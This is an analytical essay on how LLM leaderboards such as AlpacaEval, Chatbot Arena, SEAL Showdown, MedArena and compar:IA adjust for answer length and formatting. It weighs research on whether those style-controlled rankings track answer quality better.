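D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) object in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that AlpacaEval does not check positivity, which here requires a model to sometimes write answers about as short as the baseline's.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest that a failure of positivity may have inflated one of their own results, though they did not test this. They had trained a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to imitate answers from GPT-4 Turbo, and its answers became 1,883 characters longer on average. Its length-controlled win rate looked too high to them, given its performance on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark that checks answers against known correct ones. It scored 43.9 on that benchmark, compared with 41.5 before training and 49.1 for the best version they trained.

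The AlpacaEval formula makes the explanation plausible. If a model's answers are longer than the baseline's by at least three standard deviations on every instruction, tanh(d / s) is always close to 1. The length term is then effectively the same for every instruction, as is the difference in strength between the models, so the data can't show how much of their combined effect comes from each. The penalty on φ_m favours attributing it to strength. A model whose answers are always much longer than the baseline's could therefore keep most of the advantage that length gives it, while a model whose answers vary more in length would lose it.

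*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a related weakness. Researchers at Meta and New York University trained a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey word limits, then had it answer the AlpacaEval instructions under different limits. Its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%, and at the best setting it scored about as well as Mistral Medium, a commercial model. The researchers conclude that developers can still manipulate the controlled score. Some of the variation may reflect real differences in quality, since very tight limits force a model to leave things out. Either way, a developer could gain up to six points by choosing the best length, without making the model more capable.

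The Meta and NYU team argue that many requests don't have a correct length unless the user gives one. "Give me information about Coco Gauff" could call for a few sentences or several pages. They therefore built a version of AlpacaEval in which each prompt includes a word limit, set to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. That shortest answer is also the baseline, and any answer over the limit loses automatically. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49% of the prompts. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues likewise suggest prompting models for shorter or longer answers when positivity fails. In both proposals, the model writes answers at the length in question, so there is no need to extrapolate from answers of other lengths. But the score then depends partly on how well a model follows length instructions, which matters little to users who never give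 any.

### Arena's style control

LMSYS introduced style control on Chatbot Arena in August 2024, to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested. Its regression adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that A beats B = (β_A − β_B) + γ_1 z_1 + γ_2 z_2 + γ_3 z_3 + γ_4 z_4

The β's are the models' ratings. The z's are differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold passages and lists, and each γ is the weight that voters appear to give to one of these. If f is the feature in question, then before rescaling

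z = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Two answers that differ by 20 tokens have a z of 0.02 if they are 500 and 520 tokens long, but 0.33 if they are 20 and 40 tokens long. AlpacaEval's formula would treat both pairs alike. For the 300-word and 80-word fever answers, z is 0.58.

The relative difference works less well for formatting, where counts are often zero. If one answer has headers and the other has none, z is 1, the largest possible value, whether the first answer has one header or twelve. The header feature therefore often records little more than whether only one of the answers has headers.

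Arena uses the same four γ's for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each. This makes Arena's version harder to manipulate, because one developer's answers have little influence on coefficients estimated from everyone's votes. It also eases the positivity problem, because even if one model always writes long answers, the effect of length can be estimated from votes on other models. But this works only if voters respond to length in the same way whichever model wrote the answer. For each extra unit of length, the adjustment deducts the same amount from a model that pads its answers as from one that adds useful detail.

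LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

LMSYS rescales the features to make their coefficients comparable. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, then an increase of one standard deviation in an answer's relative length multiplies its odds of winning by e^0.249, or 1.28. Between two otherwise evenly matched answers, this raises the longer one's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. The increase is equivalent to about 43 points on the conventional Elo scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one.

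The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression includes length. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so most of the apparent advantage of lists reflects their length. The coefficient for length barely changes when formatting is included. LMSYS concludes that length is the dominant style factor and formatting is secondary. This is a fair conclusion about the features LMSYS measured, but it did not measure content, so the coefficient for length may include some of the effect of containing more information.

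### How the ranks changed

The coefficients predict individual votes only weakly, but many models had similar ratings, so small adjustments could change their ranks. After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, fell from 6th to 18th, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The latest ChatGPT model stayed first. On a subset of difficult prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and Grok-2-mini fell from 5th to 13th. LMSYS said that Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially, but in its tables the model stayed 6th overall and moved only from 4th to 3rd on difficult prompts.

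How far a model moves in the ranking depends on the style of its answers as well as on the coefficients. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, while controlling for formatting alone moved it to 8th, even though length has the larger coefficient. This is probably because its answers had unusually little formatting. Controlling for both put it 10th. A model's rank under "style control" therefore depends on which features the analyst includes.

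These ranks also look more precise than they were. The site, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, has since explained that it used to report only an "optimistic" rank, the best position consistent with the uncertainty in a model's score. Several models could share 6th place, and a new model with few votes could rank high because its score was uncertain. The site now gives each model a unique rank based on its estimated score, along with the range of ranks it could plausibly hold. Grok-2-mini's fall of 12 places was large by any method, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rise of two could easily be noise.

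The rescaling caused by non-collapsibility cannot explain the movements. With a coefficient as small as 0.249, adding length to the regression should stretch the ratings by only about 1%, and stretching all of them equally would not change their order.

### The experiment that LMSYS planned

Because step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, Arena's regression may remove some real improvement along with the effect of length. To deal with this, LMSYS said it looked forward to running randomised trials of length, Markdown and other features, which would randomly assign which voters saw the long or heavily formatted version of an answer. The copy of the post now on Arena's website, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, still describes the trials as future work and reports no results.

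*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an April 2025 post by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added the number of emojis and the tone of each answer to the regression. A language model classified tone on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The length coefficient was 0.238, almost the same as before, and the emoji coefficient was close to zero. Very positive answers had a small positive coefficient (0.029), while the coefficients for neutral and negative answers were below zero (−0.026 and −0.043).

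Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking after this adjustment, and Claude 3.7 rose. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama model was customised to optimise for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). When developers train a model to please voters, style control at least makes it harder to climb the ranking through the features it measures.

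However, tone is not always separate from content. Chen and colleagues found that very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, and they suggest that users had asked for this with prompts such as "Roast me". For those users, a harsh tone is part of a correct answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but this figure is not adjusted for length or for which models were competing. Chen and colleagues again describe their analysis as observational, and say that positive answers may simply tend to be better.

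Arena still maintains style-controlled results. In *Text style control is out of sync*, a discussion on the page for Arena's public dataset, andreferretti pointed out that a Gemini model in the website's top ten was missing from the style-controlled table. An Arena employee updated the table by hand and promised to look into updating it automatically. LLM Reference, an independent site that tracks leaderboards, labels the style-controlled text ranking of October 2026 as Arena's "default view". If that is right, style control, which began as an alternative way of reading the leaderboard, is now built into the scores visitors see first.

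LMArena also changed other parts of its method in July 2025. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it began removing most copies of very common prompts, which cut about 10% of votes, and changed how it weights comparisons between models that appear often. The 2024 rank changes therefore show how style control affected one set of models and votes, and its effect on today's ranking could be quite different.

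### Two leaderboards that followed

Other organisations have adapted the method. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) ranks general assistants by the votes of people using Scale's own chat application. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedArena*, collected votes from clinicians who asked medical questions of their own. The four leaderboards make different choices:

| | Judges | Style features | How the regression measures a difference | Style coefficients |
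|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | A language model | Length | In standard deviations, levelling off | One per model |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a website | Length, headers, bold, lists | Relative to the total | Shared |
| SEAL Showdown | Users of a chat application | Length, Markdown elements, loading time | Simple difference | Shared |
| MedArena | Clinicians | Length, headers, bold, lists, citations | Relative to the total, except for citations | Shared |

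Showdown occasionally interrupts a user's ordinary conversation to ask them to compare an answer from the model they are already using with one from another, anonymous model, without showing which is which. Before adjusting for style, Scale AI adds a term for whether an answer came from the model already in use. A popular model will more often be the one in use, and that status could affect its chances of winning regardless of what it writes. "Confounder" therefore describes this status much better than it describes length, which is a feature of the answer itself.

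Scale AI justifies controlling for length with its raw win rates, which were 20% for answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing answer and 67% for answers 2,000 tokens longer. After Scale AI adjusted for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, fell from 1st to 4th, and GPT-5 Chat rose from 2nd to 1st.

The adjustment for formatting had a different justification. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text when Scale AI used them through the API, and Scale AI chose not to prompt them to use Markdown. Adjusting for Markdown alone moved o3 from 9th to 5th. If o3's answers lacked formatting because of how Scale AI accessed the model, and people using it elsewhere would have seen headings and lists, then removing the penalty corrects for test conditions, much like correcting for home advantage in sport. But for users who get the same plain text, the adjusted ranking leaves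 out a drawback they would experience.

Controlling for loading time is harder to justify. Slower answers did better in Scale AI's regression, although one would expect people to dislike waiting. Scale AI suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but adds that unmeasured confounders could also explain the result. One candidate is the long chain of reasoning that some models generate before they answer, which takes time and can improve the answer. If so, controlling for loading time would remove some of the benefit of reasoning. When loading time was the only control, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering fell from 2nd to 7th, while the non-reasoning version fell only to 4th. Scale AI found that reasoning helped on harder prompts, but most prompts on Showdown were easy.

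MedArena is much smaller, with 1,571 votes on 12 models by November 2025. Wu and colleagues call their regression a "confounder analysis" and say that it separates substantive content from "spurious presentation variations". In doing so, they assume that formatting is a confounder, but the regression would be the same if formatting helped clinicians find what they needed.

The coefficients differ markedly from Arena's. Bold text has the largest, at 0.631, which means that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text would win an otherwise even contest about 65% of the time. The coefficient for lists is −0.399. Both confidence intervals are wide, and the regression may have trouble separating the two effects because models often use bold text and lists together and there are so few votes.

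Clinicians' preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. In the regression, however, the coefficient for length was 0.118 and not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.073 to 0.322, which includes both zero and Arena's 0.249, so there are too few votes to tell whether MedArena's clinicians care about length as much as Arena's voters do or not at all. Wu and colleagues' inference that length does not meaningfully contribute to perceived quality once other factors are controlled is therefore too strong.

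Wu and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.96 between ratings with and without style control, and take this as evidence that the rankings are robust. With a correlation that high, anyone choosing between a strong and a weak model would reach much the same conclusion from either set of ratings. But some models still moved when style was controlled. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from 1st to 3rd, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 50 points, though it remained near the bottom. The correlation also doesn't show which set of ratings is closer to the truth, since the two would still agree if they shared an error.

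MedArena's style features include whether an answer cites sources. For a doctor, a citation can be a reason to trust an answer and a way to check it, and a false one is a serious fault. One clinician rejected an answer because it seemed to cite a reference that didn't exist. The regression includes only whether a citation is present, so it treats a real guideline and an invented paper the same. The small coefficient for citations (0.113) could therefore be an average of a positive effect from real sources and a negative effect from false ones.

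## How much of the length effect is information

A length coefficient could reflect a preference for long answers or for the information that longer answers tend to contain. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, using AlpacaEval with a version of GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. They concluded that length affects win rates mainly because longer answers contain more information.

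### Desirability and information mass

Hu and colleagues divide an answer's quality, as a particular judge sees it, into two parts. Desirability is the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It covers such things as correctness, consistency and toxicity, and by definition it does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, given the instruction, and it usually grows with length. The central assumption is that

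quality ∝ desirability + information mass

They measure information mass by conditional entropy, using a formula that von Neumann devised for quantum mechanics:

entropy = −Σ λ_i log λ_i

The λ's are the eigenvalues of a matrix, scaled to add up to 1. Researchers who apply the formula to text usually build the matrix from a language model's internal representations of the words. Entropy is low if those representations are similar and high if they vary in many ways. Repeating the same text adds nothing new, so the entropy should hardly change.

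However, entropy measures variety, which is not necessarily useful. In the fever example, a false statement about cold remedies could have the same entropy as the true one.

This is a problem for the additive assumption, which makes an extra unit of information worth the same in every answer. A detail is usually worth having only if it is correct and relevant, so the two parts should interact. The formula also has no weights, so the amount of information that makes up for a loss of desirability depends on the scale used for entropy. Hu and colleagues did not fit the equation to data, and tested only whether each part moves the win rate in the expected direction.

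### Repetition, digression and detail

To vary desirability, Hu and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to be biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or verbose, or to be relevant or logical. They kept average entropy as close as they could to that of GPT-4's ordinary answers, which by construction score 50% against the baseline. Win rates were well below 50% for the first five prompts and above 50% for the last two.

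They also pasted each ordinary answer three times in a row. This tripled the length without adding information, and the win rate fell below 50%, so extra length alone was not enough to make GPT-4 prefer an answer. But GPT-4 may still have favored length to some degree, because an answer repeated three times looks broken, and the penalty for that could have outweighed a length bonus. With Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, as the judge, the tripled answers had a significantly higher win rate. Llama 3 70B gave results like GPT-4's.

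The verbose answers are weaker evidence about length because the prompt called for "trivial information", unrelated details and tangential anecdotes, which made the answers off topic as well as wordy. They show that the judge penalises digression, but not how it treats on-topic padding.

Hu and colleagues varied information mass by asking GPT-4 either to limit its answer to the most crucial points or to cover all relevant aspects thoroughly. The detailed answers won 65.8% of comparisons with the baseline, and the concise ones won 16.0%. The detailed answers also had higher entropy than the concise ones.

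These results fit the view that longer answers contain more information and the judge rewards that information. But the prompts changed length and information together, and may have changed organisation and formatting too, so the experiments do not show what share of the 50-point gap between concise and detailed answers comes from information. Measuring that share would also require pairs that differ in information but not in length, such as a dense 200-word answer and a thin one of the same length.

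### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu and colleagues propose AdapAlpaca, a benchmark that controls for length. For each instruction, it has five GPT-4 answers, each written to fit a different length range. The judge compares a model's answer with the GPT-4 answer in the same range, so a 700-word answer no longer gains from being compared with a 300-word one.

The reference answers show one model answering the same instructions at very different lengths. The win rates below are against AlpacaEval's usual baseline, whose answers average 364 words.

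| Range (words) | Average words | Entropy | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

Word count increases sixfold from the shortest range to the longest, but entropy increases by only a quarter. The raw win rate peaks at 600–800 words and then falls, even though entropy keeps rising. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers lose desirability, for example by becoming less consistent. This is plausible, but it contradicts their definition of desirability as independent of length.

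The length-controlled scores rise by 10 points over the first four ranges, while the raw scores rise by 50. In the last range, the controlled score drops by 18 points and the raw score by 4. Answers this long are rarely close to the baseline's length, so the controlled score depends heavily on extrapolation.

Matching avoids that extrapolation and doesn't require a curve for the effect of length, but it assumes that the reference answers are a fair comparison at every length. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that making an answer fit a given length may alter its meaning or quality. If a question needs only one line, a 900-word reference will be mostly padding, and a model that pads its answer just as badly won't be penalized for it.

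One of their own examples has this problem. A model wrote more than 500 words when asked whether a tweet was offensive. Human raters preferred AlpacaEval's much shorter baseline answer, while GPT-4 preferred the long one. When the long answer was compared with one of similar length instead, people and GPT-4 agreed. Hu and colleagues count this as a success for AdapAlpaca, but the new comparison no longer reflects the raters' complaint that the answer was too long.

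The ranges are also wide. A 50-word answer may be compared with a reference of about 150 words, and going from 199 to 201 words raises the typical reference length from 146 words to 355. Above 1,000 words there is no reference at all. An analyst could ask GPT-4 to write one, but nobody can add matches to votes already collected on a site like Chatbot Arena. With those votes, the analyst would have to drop every pair without a match, and the result would apply only to prompts on which both models wrote similar amounts. A regression would keep those pairs but rely on an assumption in place of the missing matches.

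Like regression, matching also removes the credit for useful information that a model includes because it writes more, as in Case 2.

Hu and colleagues used AdapAlpaca to study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They tested three sizes of Tülu 2, an open model, and found that DPO raised average answer length from around 200 words to around 275. Win rates rose by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points on AlpacaEval, and by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points on AdapAlpaca, so most of the gain remained after matching for length. The true share could be higher, because the added length would have moved many answers into a range where they were compared with much longer answers.

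### What human raters preferred

Hu and colleagues also recruited 25 people from the technology industry with expertise in language models to judge the same answers. Five people rated each part of the dataset, with the two answers in random positions. They judged the concise and detailed answers, as well as answers to a "Quality Enhancement" prompt, which asked GPT-4 to be richly detailed, relevant and logical.

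| GPT-4's answers | Humans, usual baseline | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | Humans, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.81% | 15.96% | 35.16% | 29.56% | 28.44% |
| Detailed | 61.61% | 65.83% | 54.13% | 56.02% | 55.36% |
| Quality-enhanced | 66.70% | 70.16% | 49.37% | 58.88% | 57.81% |

The raw scores are 3 to 5 points above the human ones. Measured against the human scores, the length-controlled scores are 24.4 points too high for concise answers, 7.5 too low for detailed ones and 17.3 too low for quality-enhanced ones. People preferred the quality-enhanced answers to the baseline two-thirds of the time, but length control puts them slightly below the baseline and also below the detailed answers. With matched references, the judge is within 1.2 points of the human raters in every row. The average gap is 0.95 points (the paper gives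 0.99 because it misprints one of the differences).

Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length after the fact is unreliable. But the human raters compared answers of different lengths. If people value length, or the information that comes with it, their verdicts should differ from an equal-length score even when the regression works perfectly.

People may well value length for its own sake. Hu and colleagues trace the bias of LLM judges back to human labels, because they found that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones in 14 public preference datasets. In their own table, the gap between concise and quality-enhanced answers was 56 points for the human raters and 54 for GPT-4, so the humans don't seem to have cared less about length. GPT-4's agreement with people therefore doesn't prove that the 17 lost points reflected quality.

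The human verdicts on matched pairs are a better check on the regression, since they too compare answers of similar length. When the quality-enhanced answers faced longer references, their human win rate fell from 66.7% to 58.9%. This drop accounts for 7.8 of the 17.3 points, and it could reflect a bonus for length or the value of extra information, because matching removes both. The other 9.5 points are harder to defend, since the human win rate was still that far above the controlled score after most of the difference in length was gone.

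Hu and colleagues' other two models show a similar pattern in the same comparison. Length-controlled scores for quality-enhanced answers were 9.0 points below the matched human figure for Llama 3 70B and 2.6 points below for Qwen1.5 72B. For concise answers, the scores were 18.5 and 22.5 points above the human figure, compared with 5.6 points above for GPT-4. This fits Case 1, which predicts that the regression will underrate wordy answers and overrate terse ones when content drives length.

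Some of the discrepancy could have other causes. The regression compares answers at the baseline's length, while AdapAlpaca compares them at the tested answers' length, and a model's advantage may differ between the two lengths. Sampling error matters too, since a win rate near 50% from 805 comparisons has a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

### Do people like padding?

A more direct test gives people answers that differ only in padding. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to exaggerate one feature of an answer at a time, such as its length, jargon or vagueness. Reward models and LLM judges preferred the more verbose version about 60% of the time. Three people also judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over the five features tested, the presence of the exaggerated feature correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36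 with a reward model's choices.

This suggests that such features influence people less than they influence models, though the averages combine length with four other features. The longer rewrites may also add information. In the example Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the short answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The verbose one also mentions jogging and cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day, and the hormone cortisol. A judge who prefers the verbose answer may be rewarding those details.

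*Judging the Judges* tests five LLM judges on two sets of answer pairs. In the first set, of 50 pairs, one answer is a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, with elaboration but no new facts. In the second, of 25 pairs, one answer is complete and the other stops after roughly 40% of the text. All five judges preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of the second set. They disagreed on the padded pairs, where the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With only 50 pairs, the last two figures are compatible with no preference.

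So at least some recent judges give higher scores for length that adds no new facts, even though they can also detect completeness. How much of a length coefficient reflects padding and how much reflects information probably varies by judge, so a correction estimated for one judge may not suit another.

*AudioJudge* (2025) instead uses human verdicts to hold quality constant. It reports that when people had rated two spoken answers as a tie, every model tested as a judge preferred the longer one. If the human ties are a fair measure of equal quality, useful information cannot explain this preference. However, one judge's ranking of the models still correlated above 0.9 with the human ranking. Ties made up only about a fifth of the data, and the preference for length did not favour particular models.

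Another approach is to measure how much of an answer is redundant. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes ConCISE, a metric that compresses an answer in several ways and uses an LLM judge to check whether the shortened text keeps the meaning and the named entities. Unlike entropy, this is close to what people usually mean by padding.

### When the extra information is wrong

Even if judges reward information, the information may be false. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied models that judge answers to questions about images. One question asked for the name of a park, but the image did not show the name. The judge preferred an answer that invented a name to one that admitted the name wasn't visible, even though the same model, when asked the question directly, recognised that the name could not be determined.

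To measure this tendency, Zou and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two answers was more informative, without showing it the image. They then compared how often each judge agreed with human raters when the raters preferred the more informative answer and when they preferred the less informative one. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with the raters 85% of the time in the first case and 26% in the second, a gap of 59 points. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the gap was still 45 points. Across four judges and two benchmarks, the gaps for such pairs ranged from 26 to 45.5 points.

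Controlling for length therefore leaves much of the preference for information in place, even when the information is wrong. The size of the gap depends on Zou and colleagues' assumption that human raters are unbiased. But the park example shows that adding information mass to desirability is too simple, because the invented name made the answer more informative and worse.

Correctness can also depend on length. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words. They then checked each factual statement against Wikipedia and, where necessary, Google. The share of supported statements fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. For descriptions of things other than people, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

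The main reason longer answers are less accurate seems to be that the model runs out of facts it knows well. Text covering two topics in 200 words each was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than text covering one topic in 400 words. When Zhao and colleagues introduced errors into the opening sentences of biographies, the rest did not become less accurate overall. Hu and colleagues include correctness in desirability, so here too desirability changes with length.

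A longer biography still contains much more information. If the number of factual statements grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography has almost five times as many supported statements as a 100-word one, and between eight and nine times as many unsupported ones. That may be worthwhile for someone curious about an actor, but for the fever patient, one wrong statement about a dose could outweigh everything useful in the extra 400 words.

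## Whether style-controlled rankings track quality better

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arena has shown its style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025. The French government's arena, compar:IA, also controls for style by default. Defenders say that length and layout sway voters without making answers better, so removing their influence makes a ranking reflect substance more closely. They also say a controlled ranking is harder to game, because a developer gains little by adding headings. Critics reply that clear structure and completeness are part of helpfulness, so controlling for style takes credit away from models that deserve it.

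A few headings may help readers, but a ranking that rewards every extra heading still encourages developers to game it by adding more than readers need. Style control also leaves some reward for good layout. It subtracts only the average effect of, say, ten headings, so a model that places its ten headings unusually well still gets credit for the placement.

Researchers need some measure of quality besides the votes to tell whether the controlled ranking is also more accurate.

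### When wrong answers beat short ones

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write deliberately flawed answers to 40 general questions. Some had minor factual errors, such as invented names or wrong numbers. Others had major ones, such as advice to relieve stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day. A third group was accurate but had spelling or grammar mistakes typical of someone learning English. Each type of answer, including the correct one, had a version of about 100 words and another of about 50.

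Crowd workers and two LLM judges compared every pair of answer types in both orders. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged a sample of 200 pairs. The table shows some of the resulting Elo ratings. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
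| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Grammatical errors, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Crowd workers rated the long answers with major errors 55 points above the short correct ones, while the experts rated them 137 points below. Both LLM judges also preferred the short correct answers to those with major errors, but not to long answers with several minor errors. The LLM judges penalised bad grammar more than major factual errors, whereas the experts did the opposite. So Wu and Aji's main finding, that judges penalise factual errors less than brevity or bad grammar, depends on who is judging and how serious the errors are.

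Length control would improve the crowd workers' ranking. Halving the length lowered scores by an average of 93 points across the six types of answer. If we add those points to the short answers' scores, the correct short answer moves 38 points ahead of the long one with major errors, which is surely the right order.

The lead is small because the crowd workers hardly noticed the errors. Even when both answers had 100 words, the correct one led the one with major errors by only 66 points, which corresponds to about 59% of the vote. Style control can't correct this, because it has nothing to adjust when answers have the same length and layout. If voters don't check facts, the ranking will give factual accuracy too little weight, with or without style control.

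Wu and Aji proposed asking judges for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. This worked for GPT-4, which then rated the short correct answers 165 points higher for accuracy than the long answers with several minor errors. The crowd workers, however, gave almost the same accuracy rating to short correct answers and short answers with major errors.

The experts' helpfulness ratings support the critics. The experts rated the 100-word correct answers at 1208 and the 50-word ones at 979, which implies that the longer answer would win almost four times in five. Wu and Aji attribute this to the extra information in longer answers. Length control would remove much of this preference too, even though the experts were the best at spotting errors.

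### LLM judges and tests with known answers

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked in *Style Outweighs Substance* whether the models LLM judges prefer also do well on tests with known answers. Among eight leading models, scores on two collections of such tests, LiveBench and HELM, had a correlation of 0.94. Scores on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares answers to 500 questions, had a correlation of only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM. Chatbot Arena's human votes correlated a little more strongly with the two, at 0.65 and 0.68.

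These figures cover only eight models, too few to support the claim in the paper's abstract that LLM-judge preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. With a sample that small, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be distinguishable from zero, so the true relationship could be fairly strong or absent.

Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench from 19 existing tests and used it to score small Llama models before and after preference training with DPO. One model's Arena-Hard score rose from 18.0 to 40.8, while its world knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8. Its safety score rose by 5 points, and its instruction-following score rose by 1.9, which was within the margin of error. Two other models also scored higher on Arena-Hard and lost some knowledge. Defenders of style control can fairly cite this as evidence that developers can raise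 a model's preference ranking without making it much more capable.

Feuer and colleagues also had LLM judges score each answer overall and on five criteria. Across models, the style score correlated with the overall score at 0.999, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. Because the same judge gave all the scores, its overall verdict may have influenced its style score, so the correlation doesn't prove that style decided the verdicts.

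In another experiment, the researchers altered the answers of the highest-scoring model. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, compressing the answers as far as possible lowered it by 63%, and making them obnoxiously sarcastic lowered it by 96%. These penalties are hard to compare, because one false statement leaves most of a long answer intact, while compression and sarcasm alter every sentence. The larger penalty for sarcasm is therefore only weak evidence that the judge gives tone too much weight relative to accuracy.

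None of this tests style control itself. Adjusting for length and Markdown would leave the penalty for sarcasm in place. Feuer and colleagues recommend tests with known answers instead of adjusted preference scores. SOS-Bench, however, equates helpfulness with following instructions, so a model that explained the same facts more clearly would not score higher.

### What French voters preferred

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, compared rankings before and after style control. They analysed 137,293 French-language votes from compar:IA in which the voter chose a winner, and ranked the 116 models with at least 100 votes. In 11% of cases the conversation continued after the vote, so they measured only the text visible when the user voted.

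Their regression has the same form as Arena's but more features. It covers formatting (bold text, headers, lists, code blocks and emojis) as well as length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. They measured variety mainly as the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 tokens, a measure that hardly depends on an answer's total length.

When Zilinskas and colleagues included only formatting in their regression, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 20.4% higher odds of winning. After they added length and language, the figure fell to 11.0%, which would raise an even chance of winning to about 53%. Length was associated with 8.3% higher odds and varied vocabulary with 16.8%. Lists no longer had a significant association. Arena's coefficient for lists similarly shrank once LMSYS added length.

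The association with length was much stronger among short answers, at 44.6% per standard deviation, than among long ones, at 6.3%. This pattern would appear if voters wanted completeness, since a short answer is more likely to leave out something they needed, but also if they simply liked longer answers up to a point.

Formatting also seemed to matter more where it had a purpose. Code blocks were associated with 13% higher odds of being preferred for coding requests and 6% lower odds for writing tasks. Zilinskas and colleagues treat these figures as exploratory because they sorted the prompts by keyword and could not classify about a third of them. If the pattern is real, an adjustment that uses one coefficient for all prompts would deduct too little for code blocks in programming answers and too much elsewhere.

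Controlling for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. The public leaderboard, which uses its own version of style control and a later set of votes, shows similarly large movements. On 27 July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

The belief that GPT-5.3 is the better model is not independent evidence that the controlled ranking tracks quality better, though people who already hold that belief will find the ranking more convincing. The controlled ranking was also surprising in places, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed 4th while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 15th to 27th.

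### The comparison with capability benchmarks

Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use arena votes. The broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Most of the others test science, mathematics, programming or abstract puzzle-solving. The table gives the rank correlations and how much controlling for formatting changed them.

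| Benchmark | Models in common | Raw ranking | Formatting controlled | All features controlled | Change from formatting control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 | −0.014 (−0.079 to 0.054) |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 | −0.011 (−0.063 to 0.035) |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 | −0.044 (−0.223 to 0.000) |
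| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 | −0.142 (−0.485 to 0.097) |
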